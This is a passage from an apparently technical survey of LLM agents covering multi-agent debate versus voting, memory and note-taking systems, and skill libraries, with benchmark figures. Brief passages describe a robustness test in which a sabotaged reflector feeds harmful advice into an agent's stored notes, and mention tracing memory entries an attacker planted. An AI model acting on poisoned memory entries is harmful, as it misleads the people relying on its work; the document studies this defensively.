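| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The only statistically clear difference between debate and voting was on common sense, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), mostly because the agents had to reread each other's answers. Ferreira and colleagues found that some long debates had overflowed the context window without warning. Correcting this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit into a tie, so the same error could have lowered debate's scores in earlier comparisons.

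They chose small models because the strongest models already answer almost every question in such tests correctly, which leaves little for debate to improve. The tie may therefore not hold for harder problems and stronger models.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) changed the comparison by letting agents revise their answers alone. On difficult exam questions, isolated revision matched or beat debate with all three models tested. Both did much better than a single direct answer, so the benefit seems to come from having another go and not from reading what the other agents wrote. (This is a better result for self-review than most of the tests on reasoning models found, but the starting point here was a direct answer.)

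Two methods can perform about equally well on average but differ widely on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did only slightly better than voting overall, because its many wins and losses largely cancelled out. Using debate only on the questions where it helps would improve results considerably, but the pattern of the first votes could not be used to identify those questions.

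### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues explain the tie with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three of the five give the right answer. Adding three and two to the weights makes them 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, each agent's probability of being right rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right it falls to 7/15, or 47%. The gains and losses balance exactly:

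expected belief in the right answer after a round = belief before the round

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A debate can raise or lower an agent's accuracy, but on average it does not raise it. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round.

The theorem is about each agent's chance of being right, but debate can still make the group's vote less accurate. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If a debate leaves each agent's accuracy at 70% but makes them all agree, a vote afterwards is right only 70% of the time. If the agents instead all adopt the answer most of them gave at first, each one improves from 70% to 78.4%, but the group does no better than if it had voted at the start.

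Some evidence suggests that debate reduces independence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate among three agents with their first vote and with the same number of rounds of each agent reflecting alone. Debate improved little on the first vote, and it led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer more often than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than unanimity among independent agents. The paper expresses this loss of independence as an effective number of voters, which for three agents can be written as 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their successes. In the earlier example, where the agents share one answer in half of all cases, ρ is 0.5, so three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

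### Where the argument can fail

The least realistic assumption behind the martingale result is that agents only count answers. In the model, a peer's answer has the same effect whether it comes with a proof or no reasoning at all. Real agents read the reasoning and can check it, as the agent with the wrong number of rubies did. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for this private critique and shows that accuracy rises on average if the critique tends to favour the truth. It obtained such a critique by training the language model for debate, which changes the weights. Without that training, a model's critique may or may not be good enough to help.

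The theorem also assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Copies of one model satisfy this at the start, but different models may not. In a mixed group, a weak model can learn from a strong one, though the strong one can also be misled. Choi and colleagues extend the result to such groups using a group-wide measure that also stays the same on average, provided the agents still only count answers.

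A third assumption is that every peer counts equally. If agents were more confident when right, and their peers took that into account, debate would tend towards the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) investigates confidence and more varied first answers as ways to improve debate. Confidence is hard to use, since Du and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 expressed high confidence in nearly everything, even when several copies gave different answers.

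*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale theorem with an earlier theorem that reaches the opposite result under different assumptions. The earlier theorem treats debate as inference about the hidden concept behind a question. According to this theorem, the other agents' answers help an agent work out the concept, and under certain conditions the debate beats the first vote. Both theorems can be true, and which one applies depends on how real agents respond to each other.

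Choi and colleagues tested how much it would help to steer agents towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method needs an answer key, so the result shows only how much improvement is possible. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, about the same as a simple vote achieved.

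### The evidence in favour of debate

The most convincing evidence that debate can do more than voting comes from cases where every agent starts out wrong, because a vote can only choose among the answers given. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate with Bard, then Google's chatbot, about a 200 GB download at 2 GB per minute. A forced restart interrupts the download after 40%, takes 20 minutes, and makes it start again from the beginning. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it did not count the whole file in the second download. Bard answered 100, but its reasoning included the correct time for downloading the whole file. ChatGPT then added 40, 20 and 100 to get the right answer, 160, which neither had given at first. On 20 such maths problems, a very small sample, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

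Larger tests confirm that debate corrects mistakes. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. When the first majority was wrong, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, and stayed there with further exchanges.

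Zhang and colleagues think the best remedy for debate's weaknesses is to use different models. When each agent's answers came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70b, the original debate method averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% when it used only one of them. But they did not compare this with a vote among the same two models. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 mixed teams, and debate scored 1.04 points lower.

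Voting always picks the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Debate could in principle fix this. In the expense claim example, a vote would have chosen the wrong date format by two to one. Debate worked because the third agent had noticed an older entry that the others could check on the screen.

Without such a reason, the minority struggles to win over the majority. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) examined questions on which most agents began with a wrong answer. On those in economics, all three debate methods scored below 10% accuracy with Qwen3-8B. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses a small separate program, trained on patterns of behaviour in debates, to decide when to overturn the majority. Because that program is not a language model, it is less likely to repeat the agents' mistake.

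### Agents with different information

The date example suggests that debate should help most when agents know different things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* applies this idea by giving each forecasting agent different evidence. It cites a proof that a closed discussion cannot add information about the truth beyond what the agents had at the start. A discussion can still combine facts that were spread among the agents.

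Agents with tools can also find different facts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9%, agents that debated as equals scored 60.9%, and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8% over the single agent. The agents in a team could research revenue, costs and market conditions at the same time, while a single agent with the same step limit researched less.

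On a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8%. The coordinated team scored 28.2%, and a team without communication scored 17.0%. To make an item, an agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and crafts it. The coordinator gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory. The recipe was instantly available and every agent could already see the inventory, so the messages used up steps without adding anything.

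Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, which hides these large differences. The team without communication was also not a test of voting, because its last step only joined the agents' outputs.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The idea is plausible, since a better agent leaves less to improve, but the 45% figure is unreliable because they calculate it from two estimated effects, one of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their own data also include an exception. OpenAI's models scored 46.5% on financial analysis with a single agent and 79% with a coordinator. Whether a task splits into separate parts seems a better guide to when extra agents help.

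### Whether the agents acquire anything

Wang and colleagues count debate as a way to acquire a capability, since each agent improves by taking in the others' opinions. This can be true during the debate, when an agent has the others' answers in its context window and may solve a problem it would have failed alone. But the harness discards the discussion when the task ends, so if the same question comes up later, the agents have to debate it again, with the same amount of computation and the same risk of agreeing on a wrong answer.

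Under the stricter standard of Gao and colleagues, which requires a persistent effect, debate and voting therefore use a capability rather than acquire one. They can still be useful. A vote among nine answers raised the small models' accuracy on exam questions by about seven points, and a user who needs one good answer may not care whether the agent remembers it.

Agents can gain a lasting skill from a debate if its outcome is stored. Du and colleagues suggest training the base model on the results of its debates, which would change the weights. *Remember and Reweight* leaves the weights unchanged and gives the debating agents a memory of past experience. On three benchmarks, this method scored highest on the questions that most agents first answered wrong. Agents can also share the lessons they store. All of these approaches need a way to decide which answers to keep. Agreement among copies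 of one model would be a poor test, because the copies can all be wrong together, and a stored mistake would then affect later tasks.

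## Experience accumulation: keeping cases and lessons

An agent that stores the outcome of a task can use it in the next one, whether it learned the outcome from an error message, a debate or a person. This takes four operations. The agent writes something down, condenses what it has written, finds the relevant part when a new task arrives, and corrects or deletes entries that turn out to be wrong. Writing, condensing and correcting change the stored state, so they belong to the update rule U. Retrieval leaves the stored state alone and selects what the base model will read. If R is the retrieval rule, the agent's first attempt at a task x is:

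a₁ = M(x, R(S, x))

A good note therefore has no effect unless R returns it at the right moment.

The agent can store cases or lessons. A case is the trace of one task, or part of it, such as the sequence of actions that filed the train-ticket claim. A lesson is a general statement drawn from one or more cases. (An agent can also store a procedure as written steps or runnable code, which makes it a skill.)

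### What to write down

GITM, the Minecraft agent, keeps only its successful action sequences, whereas MemPrompt, a 2022 system built on GPT-3, keeps its users' corrections. MemPrompt outputs its interpretation of the question with each answer, so that the user can spot a misunderstanding. If a user asks for a word similar to "good", it might interpret "similar" as similar in sound and answer "wood". The user replies that "similar" refers to meaning, and MemPrompt stores the correction. The next time someone asks for a similar word, MemPrompt adds that correction to the prompt.

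*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested how much an agent can improve by storing only its own successes. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and started with a few human-written examples. As it worked through a set of training tasks, it saved the trace of each one it solved and consulted those traces on later tasks. On held-out tasks from ALFWorld, the household benchmark, its success rate rose from 73% to 89%. The gains were smaller on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements into new ones (55% to 64%), and on a set of database queries (75% to 79%).

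The original agent needed two or three attempts per task to match these results, and the environment had to report whether any attempt had succeeded. The agent with stored traces needed one attempt and no report, which helps when a task allows only one try. Most of the gain on ALFWorld came from the first 100 training tasks, which were enough to reach 84%, while reaching 89% took 3,500.

Sarukkai and colleagues left out failed traces because these do not show which actions caused the failure. An agent that imitated a failed trace would repeat the bad actions along with the good ones.

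The designer can also let the model choose what to record. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) examines how the company's Claude models write, use and revise their own notes. Anthropic sells these models and offers memory as part of its agent platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that memory helps.

One of its tests used database questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark of learning over a series of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. Memory raised each model's score by more than 0.18, while the two models differed by only about 0.01 at most under the same condition. Notes have a good chance of helping on this type of benchmark because what an agent learns from early questions can help with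 later ones.

On this test, the stronger models developed a routine of reflecting on the cause of a failure, verifying their explanation, and only then writing down a rule. Verification matters because a guess looks the same as a fact once it is in the notes. A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that unverified guesses and outdated records hindered later work.

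Anthropic also had two models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by beating gym leaders. Each model had a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that after about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files, often with a separate file for each battle, item or character. Fable 5 had four badges and about 43,000 characters of notes in ten files.

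Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to its choice of what to record. The model could always read its money and position from the screen, so it wrote down only what the game did not show, such as the strategies it had tried and the rules it had set itself. Sonnet 3.7 took notes on the state of the game, but these soon went out of date, and it spent more and more time rearranging them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move.

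The comparison cannot show that short notes caused the better play. More than a year of development separates the two models, and a model that plays better probably also takes better notes. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that there was only one run per model, described by the manufacturer, so chance could also explain part of the gap. A fairer test would have one model play several games with each style of note-taking. The 17 wasted steps are more direct evidence, since they show at least one way too many notes slow an agent down.

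Recording what the environment will not show again is sensible, even though the idea has not had a fair test. The expense agent doesn't need to store the price of the train ticket, which is on the receipt, but it should store the accounting program's date format, which the program does not show until an entry fails. Designers may not need to explain this principle to strong models. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write.

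### Condensing cases into lessons

A full trace can take up thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the next task. GITM deals with this by merging its successful sequences into general plans.

ExpeL (experiential learning), a 2023 system, also learns from failures. Its agent retries the training tasks it fails, so for some tasks it has both a failed trace and a successful one. A language model compares the two to find where the failed attempt went wrong. It also looks for what successes on different tasks have in common. It keeps a list of lessons from these comparisons, and can add lessons, reword them, or vote them up or down. A lesson that loses enough votes is removed. On a new task, the agent reads the list together with the most similar successful traces.

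Writing good lessons seems to take a stronger model than reusing cases does. Sarukkai and colleagues compared their agent, which reuses raw traces, with AutoManual, which turns its experience into an instruction manual. On ALFWorld, AutoManual reached 91% when it also used the larger GPT-4-turbo, but only 72% with GPT-4o-mini alone. Without a manual, GPT-4o-mini scored 73% with a few human examples, and adding raw traces raised that to 89%. The comparison is not exact, because AutoManual learned from 36 tasks and used a different set of actions.

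The note about the date format shows what can go wrong. Suppose the next claim after the train ticket is a hotel bill of 25 October 2026. The agent's memory could contain any of these notes:

| Note | Likely result on the hotel claim |
|---|---|
| "Enter 2026-10-07 in the date field." | The agent may copy the date of the train ticket, which the program accepts |
| "Take care with date formats." | The agent still does not know the format, enters 25/10/2026 and gets the message "invalid date" |
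| "Write all dates as year-month-day." | The claim goes through, but the agent may enter the wrong format in another program |
| "In the accounting program, write dates as year-month-day, for example 2026-10-07 for 7 October 2026. It rejected 07/10/2026." | The agent enters 2026-10-25 and the claim goes through |

The first note is too specific. A capable model might work out the format from it, as it could from a stored case, but a case would also show that the date came from the ticket. The second note is so general that it gives the model no new information, and the third applies a true rule too widely. The last note works because it states where the rule applies and gives an example. It also records the evidence, so a later reader can check the rule if the program starts rejecting dates again.

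Automatic methods tend to produce notes like the second one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this tendency brevity bias. They cite a study of programs that searched for better instructions for writing software tests. The programs kept producing nearly the same sentence, which asked for little more than tests that check whether the code works.

Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated rewriting can destroy good notes, a problem they call context collapse. They studied an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all the notes at each step. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%,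 below the 63.7% it reached with no notes.

Details can also disappear gradually. Suppose each full rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping any given detail. The detail then has only about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of surviving 60 rewrites. If the model instead rewrites one randomly chosen entry out of 50 at each step, each entry is rewritten 1.2 times on average over 60 steps, and a detail in it has about a 98% chance of surviving.

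ACE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes small edits of this kind. It stores its notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters, one for how often the entry helped and one for how often it did harm. The same base model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the notes in its prompt and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The reflector reads the trace and any feedback, and works out what the agent should learn from them.
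3. The curator turns those lessons into a few short entries.

An ordinary program then adds the new entries and updates the old ones in place. No language model rewrites the notes as a whole, so none can condense them to 122 tokens in one step. The program also removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the notes outgrow the context window.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of small edits by running ACE with and without them on AppWorld's tasks of normal difficulty. Averaged over two measures of success, the agent scored 53.3% with no notes, 56.9% with notes but no small edits, and 70.3% with the full method, so almost four-fifths of the gain depended on editing the notes piece by piece. This comparison is better evidence than the collapse at step 60, which was a single event. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, but ACE also raised GPT-5.1's score on the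 same tasks from 54.2% to 65.8% when the model kept learning during the test.

Longer notes are not always better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule, and that questions about Wikipedia articles often benefit more from short instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) uses a fixed procedure for taking notes, whereas *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise the procedure. The resulting notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The newer method also reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. However, accuracy on the tasks that produced the notes is weaker evidence than accuracy on held-out tasks.

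### Finding the right entry again

Many systems search their stored state by meaning. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares the embedding u of the current situation with the embedding v of each stored entry:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The program returns the few entries with the highest results.

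Which cases the agent finds depends on the text it searches with. If the expense agent searches with its task, such as "file a claim for a hotel bill", a case labelled "train ticket" may rank below a dozen cases about hotel bills. If it searches with its current step, such as "fill in the date field of the accounting program", the same case should rank near the top. If it searches only after an error, it finds the case too late to avoid the first rejection.

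Sarukkai and colleagues combined these approaches. Their agent searched once using the goal to help it write a plan, then searched again before each action using the goal, the plan and its latest reasoning. On ALFWorld, it read the six closest traces each time. An agent about to heat a potato could see how it had heated another object, even one it had found in a different room.

As the store grows, each entry is less likely to be retrieved. Sarukkai and colleagues say this is why most of the improvement came within the first quarter of the training tasks. Some added traces temporarily lowered the success rate.

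ACE can avoid the search by putting all its notes into the prompt and letting the model pick out what it needs. On AppWorld, this meant the model had to read more than twice as much text as an agent without notes. Caching can reduce the extra cost, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6%. If the notes outgrow the context window, the agent still needs to search or summarize them.

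According to IT之家, Anthropic's study divides memory into four layers: the full logs of past sessions, notes, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and a text that the model receives at the start of every session. The model doesn't have to search for this text, but it has to be short, and a mistake in it affects every later task.

Anthropic tested the wiki layer on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The documents totalled roughly 420 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki about them in 128 successive sessions. This is one use of what Anthropic calls "dreaming", in which a model reviews and reorganises stored material between tasks.

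Qubit reports how well the model then answered 25 test questions, scored by the share of grading criteria its answers met. With the wiki alone, the score rose from 13% to 48% as the wiki grew. It was 53% with only a search tool for the original documents, and 61% with both. Even the finished wiki was therefore a poorer source than the documents it summarised, and worked best as a guide to them. The gap of eight percentage points between search alone and the combination is uncertain because there were only 25 questions.

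A wiki seems to help more when the answer is spread over several documents. In a test on mergers and acquisitions, the model answered such questions with 87% accuracy using its own wiki and 73% using direct search, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki brought no clear benefit.

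Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, disputes the need for such preparation. He reports that agents searching their own raw logs matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing when the model was strong. He argues that an agent should wait to condense its records until it knows the question. An agent that condenses earlier has to guess what it will need, and can't recover details it left out unless it kept the original. Kumar published the results on the blog of Hatchery, a software vendor, so a commercial interest may be involved here too.

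The two positions agree on keeping the raw record. They differ on whether to do the work of organising it once in advance or again for each question, and the answer depends partly on how many questions there will be. Anthropic's wiki saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If building it had meant reading each of the 420 million tokens exactly once, the savings would have covered that reading after 21,000 questions. An agent that answers the same sort of question all day could reach that number, but one that rarely consults its records would do better to search the logs. (The calculation leaves out the value of better answers, which could justify the wiki much sooner.)

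### Correcting and deleting

An agent can store a mistake even when it saves only successes. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful traces led to failures when the agent used them as examples, because they contained bad decisions that had happened not to matter the first time. To find such traces, they gave each trace τ a score:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

The sums run over the tasks in which the agent retrieved the trace. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is how many times it retrieved the trace during that task. A trace retrieved five times in a task the agent solved and three times in one it failed scores 5/8, or 0.625.

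A trace can get a high score just because the agent retrieved it during easy tasks. The method reduces this problem by comparing only traces that solve the same training task and keeping the best one. Still, on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, an agent did better with the highest-scoring traces than with the lowest-scoring ones, even though every trace in both sets came from a successful attempt.

The other technique kept five separate collections of traces and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best. With both techniques, success on ALFWorld reached 93%, compared with 89% for simply storing every success. Results varied by about three points between runs, so this gain is less certain than the gain from storing traces at all. The combination also required five times as many model calls during training. With only 100 training tasks, it scored 81%, slightly below the simple method's 84%,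 probably because there were too few outcomes to judge the traces by.

On ALFWorld and database queries, GPT-4o-mini improved about as much from reading the selected traces, with its weights fixed, as from being fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning raised its scores by 23 points on ALFWorld and 4 on database queries, compared with 20 and 7 from reading the traces.

ACE depends on its reflector to recognise mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice from it. The task was to assign items in financial reports to one of 139 types. The base model scored 70.7%, and with ACE it scored 78.3%. The score fell to 76.1% when a sabotaged reflector added harmful advice at every fifth step, and to 66.7%, below the base model, when it did so at every step. Occasional bad entries did little damage, perhaps because good ones outnumbered them.

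A lack of feedback can lower scores as much as sabotage. When ACE learned during the test without the right answers, it scored 67.3% on the same task, also below the base model. A wrong label produces no error message, so the reflector had no reliable feedback. On AppWorld, where code either runs or fails, ACE gained 14.8 percentage points without the right answers, nearly as much as the 17.0 it gained with them.

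An agent can also correct its notes later by checking them against the log of what happened. Anthropic gives an example from a later part of Pokémon Red, where the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Claude used a building near the western entrance, where the player's team can heal, as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side. Each time it left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

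The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the contradiction and corrected the entry. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because both runs started from the same notes. The wrong note also explains the mistake the agent kept making. But one run of each kind cannot show how often a correction helps. If an agent had an even chance of crossing the cave whatever its notes contained, a pair of runs would still come out this way a quarter of the time. Measuring how often dreaming overlooks a wrong note or spoils a correct one would take many reviews of notes with known errors.

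Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) had already introduced dreaming in May as a trial feature for developers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a dream takes an existing store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, and writes a new store without changing the old one. A developer could therefore run an acceptance test by trying both stores on held-out tasks and keeping the better one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each entry came from, which helps trace a mistake, or an entry that an attacker planted, to its source.

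Repeatedly reviewing every note would take a lot of computation. Qubit reports that Anthropic's researchers recommend checking a note more often if it can easily go out of date or if the agent uses it a lot. The expense agent's note on the date format meets both conditions, because the agent reads it for every claim and an update to the program could make it wrong overnight.

Offline review has an advantage over asking a model to check its own answer, because the log contains evidence that the model may have overlooked or forgotten. But it can only find mistakes that show up in the log. If the accounting program had accepted 07/10/2026 but misread it as 10 July, the log would seem to support a note recommending that format. The review could catch the mistake only if the log also contained the program's preview of the date or a later complaint from the employee.

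## Skill libraries: storing procedures for reuse

A note on the date format helps with one field of the expense claim, but the agent still has to work out the rest of the form every time. It could instead store the whole procedure as a skill and load it for each new claim.

The expense claim shows how a skill differs from a tool, a trace and a lesson. The function that submits the form is a tool, which does one fixed thing when the agent calls it. The log of the train-ticket claim, including the rejected date, is a trace. "This program requires dates in year-month-day order" is a lesson, a statement that may be useful in many procedures. The skill is the sequence of steps: open a new claim, read the date and amount from the receipt, enter the date as year-month-day, attach the receipt, check the preview and submit.

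Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of skills for agents, write a skill as four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface (the skill's name, inputs and outputs). Without C, the agent can't tell when to use the skill, and without T, a procedure that calls the skill has no signal for when to continue. Many real skills don't specify all four parts, so the model has to infer the rest.

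### Voyager's library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, ran their Minecraft agent on GPT-4 and had it store its skills as code. For each task, most of which it chooses itself, it goes through the same cycle:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 writes a program. Its prompt contains the game's basic functions, relevant stored skills and an instruction to make the code general enough to reuse.
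2. **Run.** The harness runs the program in the game.
3. **Repair.** GPT-4 rewrites the program using any failure messages. In one case the game reported that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. In another, the code asked for an "acacia axe", which does not exist, and the error message led GPT-4 to make a wooden axe.
4. **Verify.** A second copy of GPT-4 reads the agent's state and judges whether it has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to change. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.
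5. **Store.** GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the successful program, and the harness files the program under the embedding of that description.
6. **Retrieve.** For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion, and the harness uses it, together with feedback from the game, to find the five closest skills.

Stored programs can call one another, so the agent can build a long procedure from short ones it has already tested.

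Step 4 is the acceptance test, and without it the agent found 73% fewer kinds of item. The test relies on the judgement of a model, which sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake can keep a good skill out of the library, while wrongly accepting a failed attempt would add a bad one.

Voyager collected 63 kinds of items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Those agents were built for text tasks and had to be adapted to Minecraft, so the runs of Voyager without its library better show what the library contributed. In one test, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and attempted four unfamiliar tasks, three times each.

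| Task | Rounds needed with the library | Rounds needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three runs failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library mostly saved Voyager time. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, because GPT-4 could work out the procedures again. The library did more for a weaker agent. AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, failed all 12 runs on its own but succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's skills.

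In the original world, the library made no clear difference to how quickly the agent made wooden and stone tools. Without it, though, the agent's discoveries levelled off later on, when earlier programs would be expected to help most. Each test had only three runs, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but later systems still use most of this cycle.

### The current format

Most skills are now written instructions, sometimes with code attached. Anthropic introduced the usual format in October 2025, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, describe it as a folder with one required file:

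```
file-expense-claim/
    SKILL.md       name, one-line description, instructions
    scripts/       optional code
    references/    optional documents
```

The agent first sees only each skill's name and description. If a description matches the task, the agent reads that skill's instructions and opens its other files or runs its scripts as needed. Developers call this progressive disclosure.

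Loading only the descriptions until a skill is needed saves a lot of space in the context window. Among the public skills that Li and colleagues could download, the median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens long. A hundred files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, whereas a hundred 30-token descriptions take up 3,000. The drawback is that the model selects files by their descriptions, so it may never open one described only as "helps with forms".

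About 60% of those public skills contained only the instruction file. Such skills are easier to write and read than Voyager's programs, but the model has to interpret the steps each time and can misread or skip one.

### Testing skills with and without practice

SkillsBench measures how much such folders help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and most would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a fixed program checks the result. Li and colleagues compared three conditions:

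1. **No skills.** The agent gets only the task.
2. **Curated skills.** The agent can also open skills that human contributors wrote or selected. These explain how to solve a class of problems but must not contain the answer, and the task never says which skill to use.
3. **Self-generated skills.** One agent writes skills for the task, and a fresh agent then attempts the task with only those.

The first two conditions covered 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One task asked the agent to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The skill specified the standard distribution and the function calls to fit it, and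 the success rate rose to 68.5%.

An ordinary skill on an ordinary task would probably help less than these gains suggest. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the chosen skills scored far above the public average for quality.

Li and colleagues tested the third condition on three combinations.

| Condition | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
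|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills | 61.2% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| No skills | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-generated skills | 34.9% | 35.5% | 24.5% |

Curated skills therefore added between 18.2 and 24.8 points, while the skills that agents wrote for themselves cost between 8.1 and 11.5.

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues cited an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-generated skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. The original task format allowed only one continuous run, so the agent using a skill could also draw on whatever it had noticed while writing it. Li and colleagues therefore designed a new format that can separate the two roles, so that a fresh agent works from the files alone. The new version also uses newer models. Because of these changes, the larger loss is not evidence that models have become worse at writing skills.

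Li and colleagues examined a few runs chosen for their extreme results to find out what went wrong. In one, the generated skill for calculating an object's mass stated that its measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The solving agent ran the script without questioning it in both attempts and got answers wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's makers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task itself may have been unclear. In another run, the first agent produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

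The most common problem was that the solving agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills, which happened in 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI. But unopened skills should not lower the score by 11 points. Some runs were also missing, though they could account for at most about one point of the Codex loss and three points of the Gemini loss. Part of the loss therefore remains unexplained, and not all of it should be attributed to bad skills.

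A more basic objection is also that the first agent had to write its skill before doing the task, and was told not to solve it. An expense agent that had never filed a claim could explain how claims generally work, but it wouldn't know that this accounting program rejects dates written as 07/10/2026. A fairer test of self-written skills would let the agent practise first.

### Learning a skill from many traces

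Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, ran this kind of test on spreadsheet tasks. Their method starts with a rough skill and improves it in three stages:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks with the rough skill, and the harness labels each trace a success or a failure.
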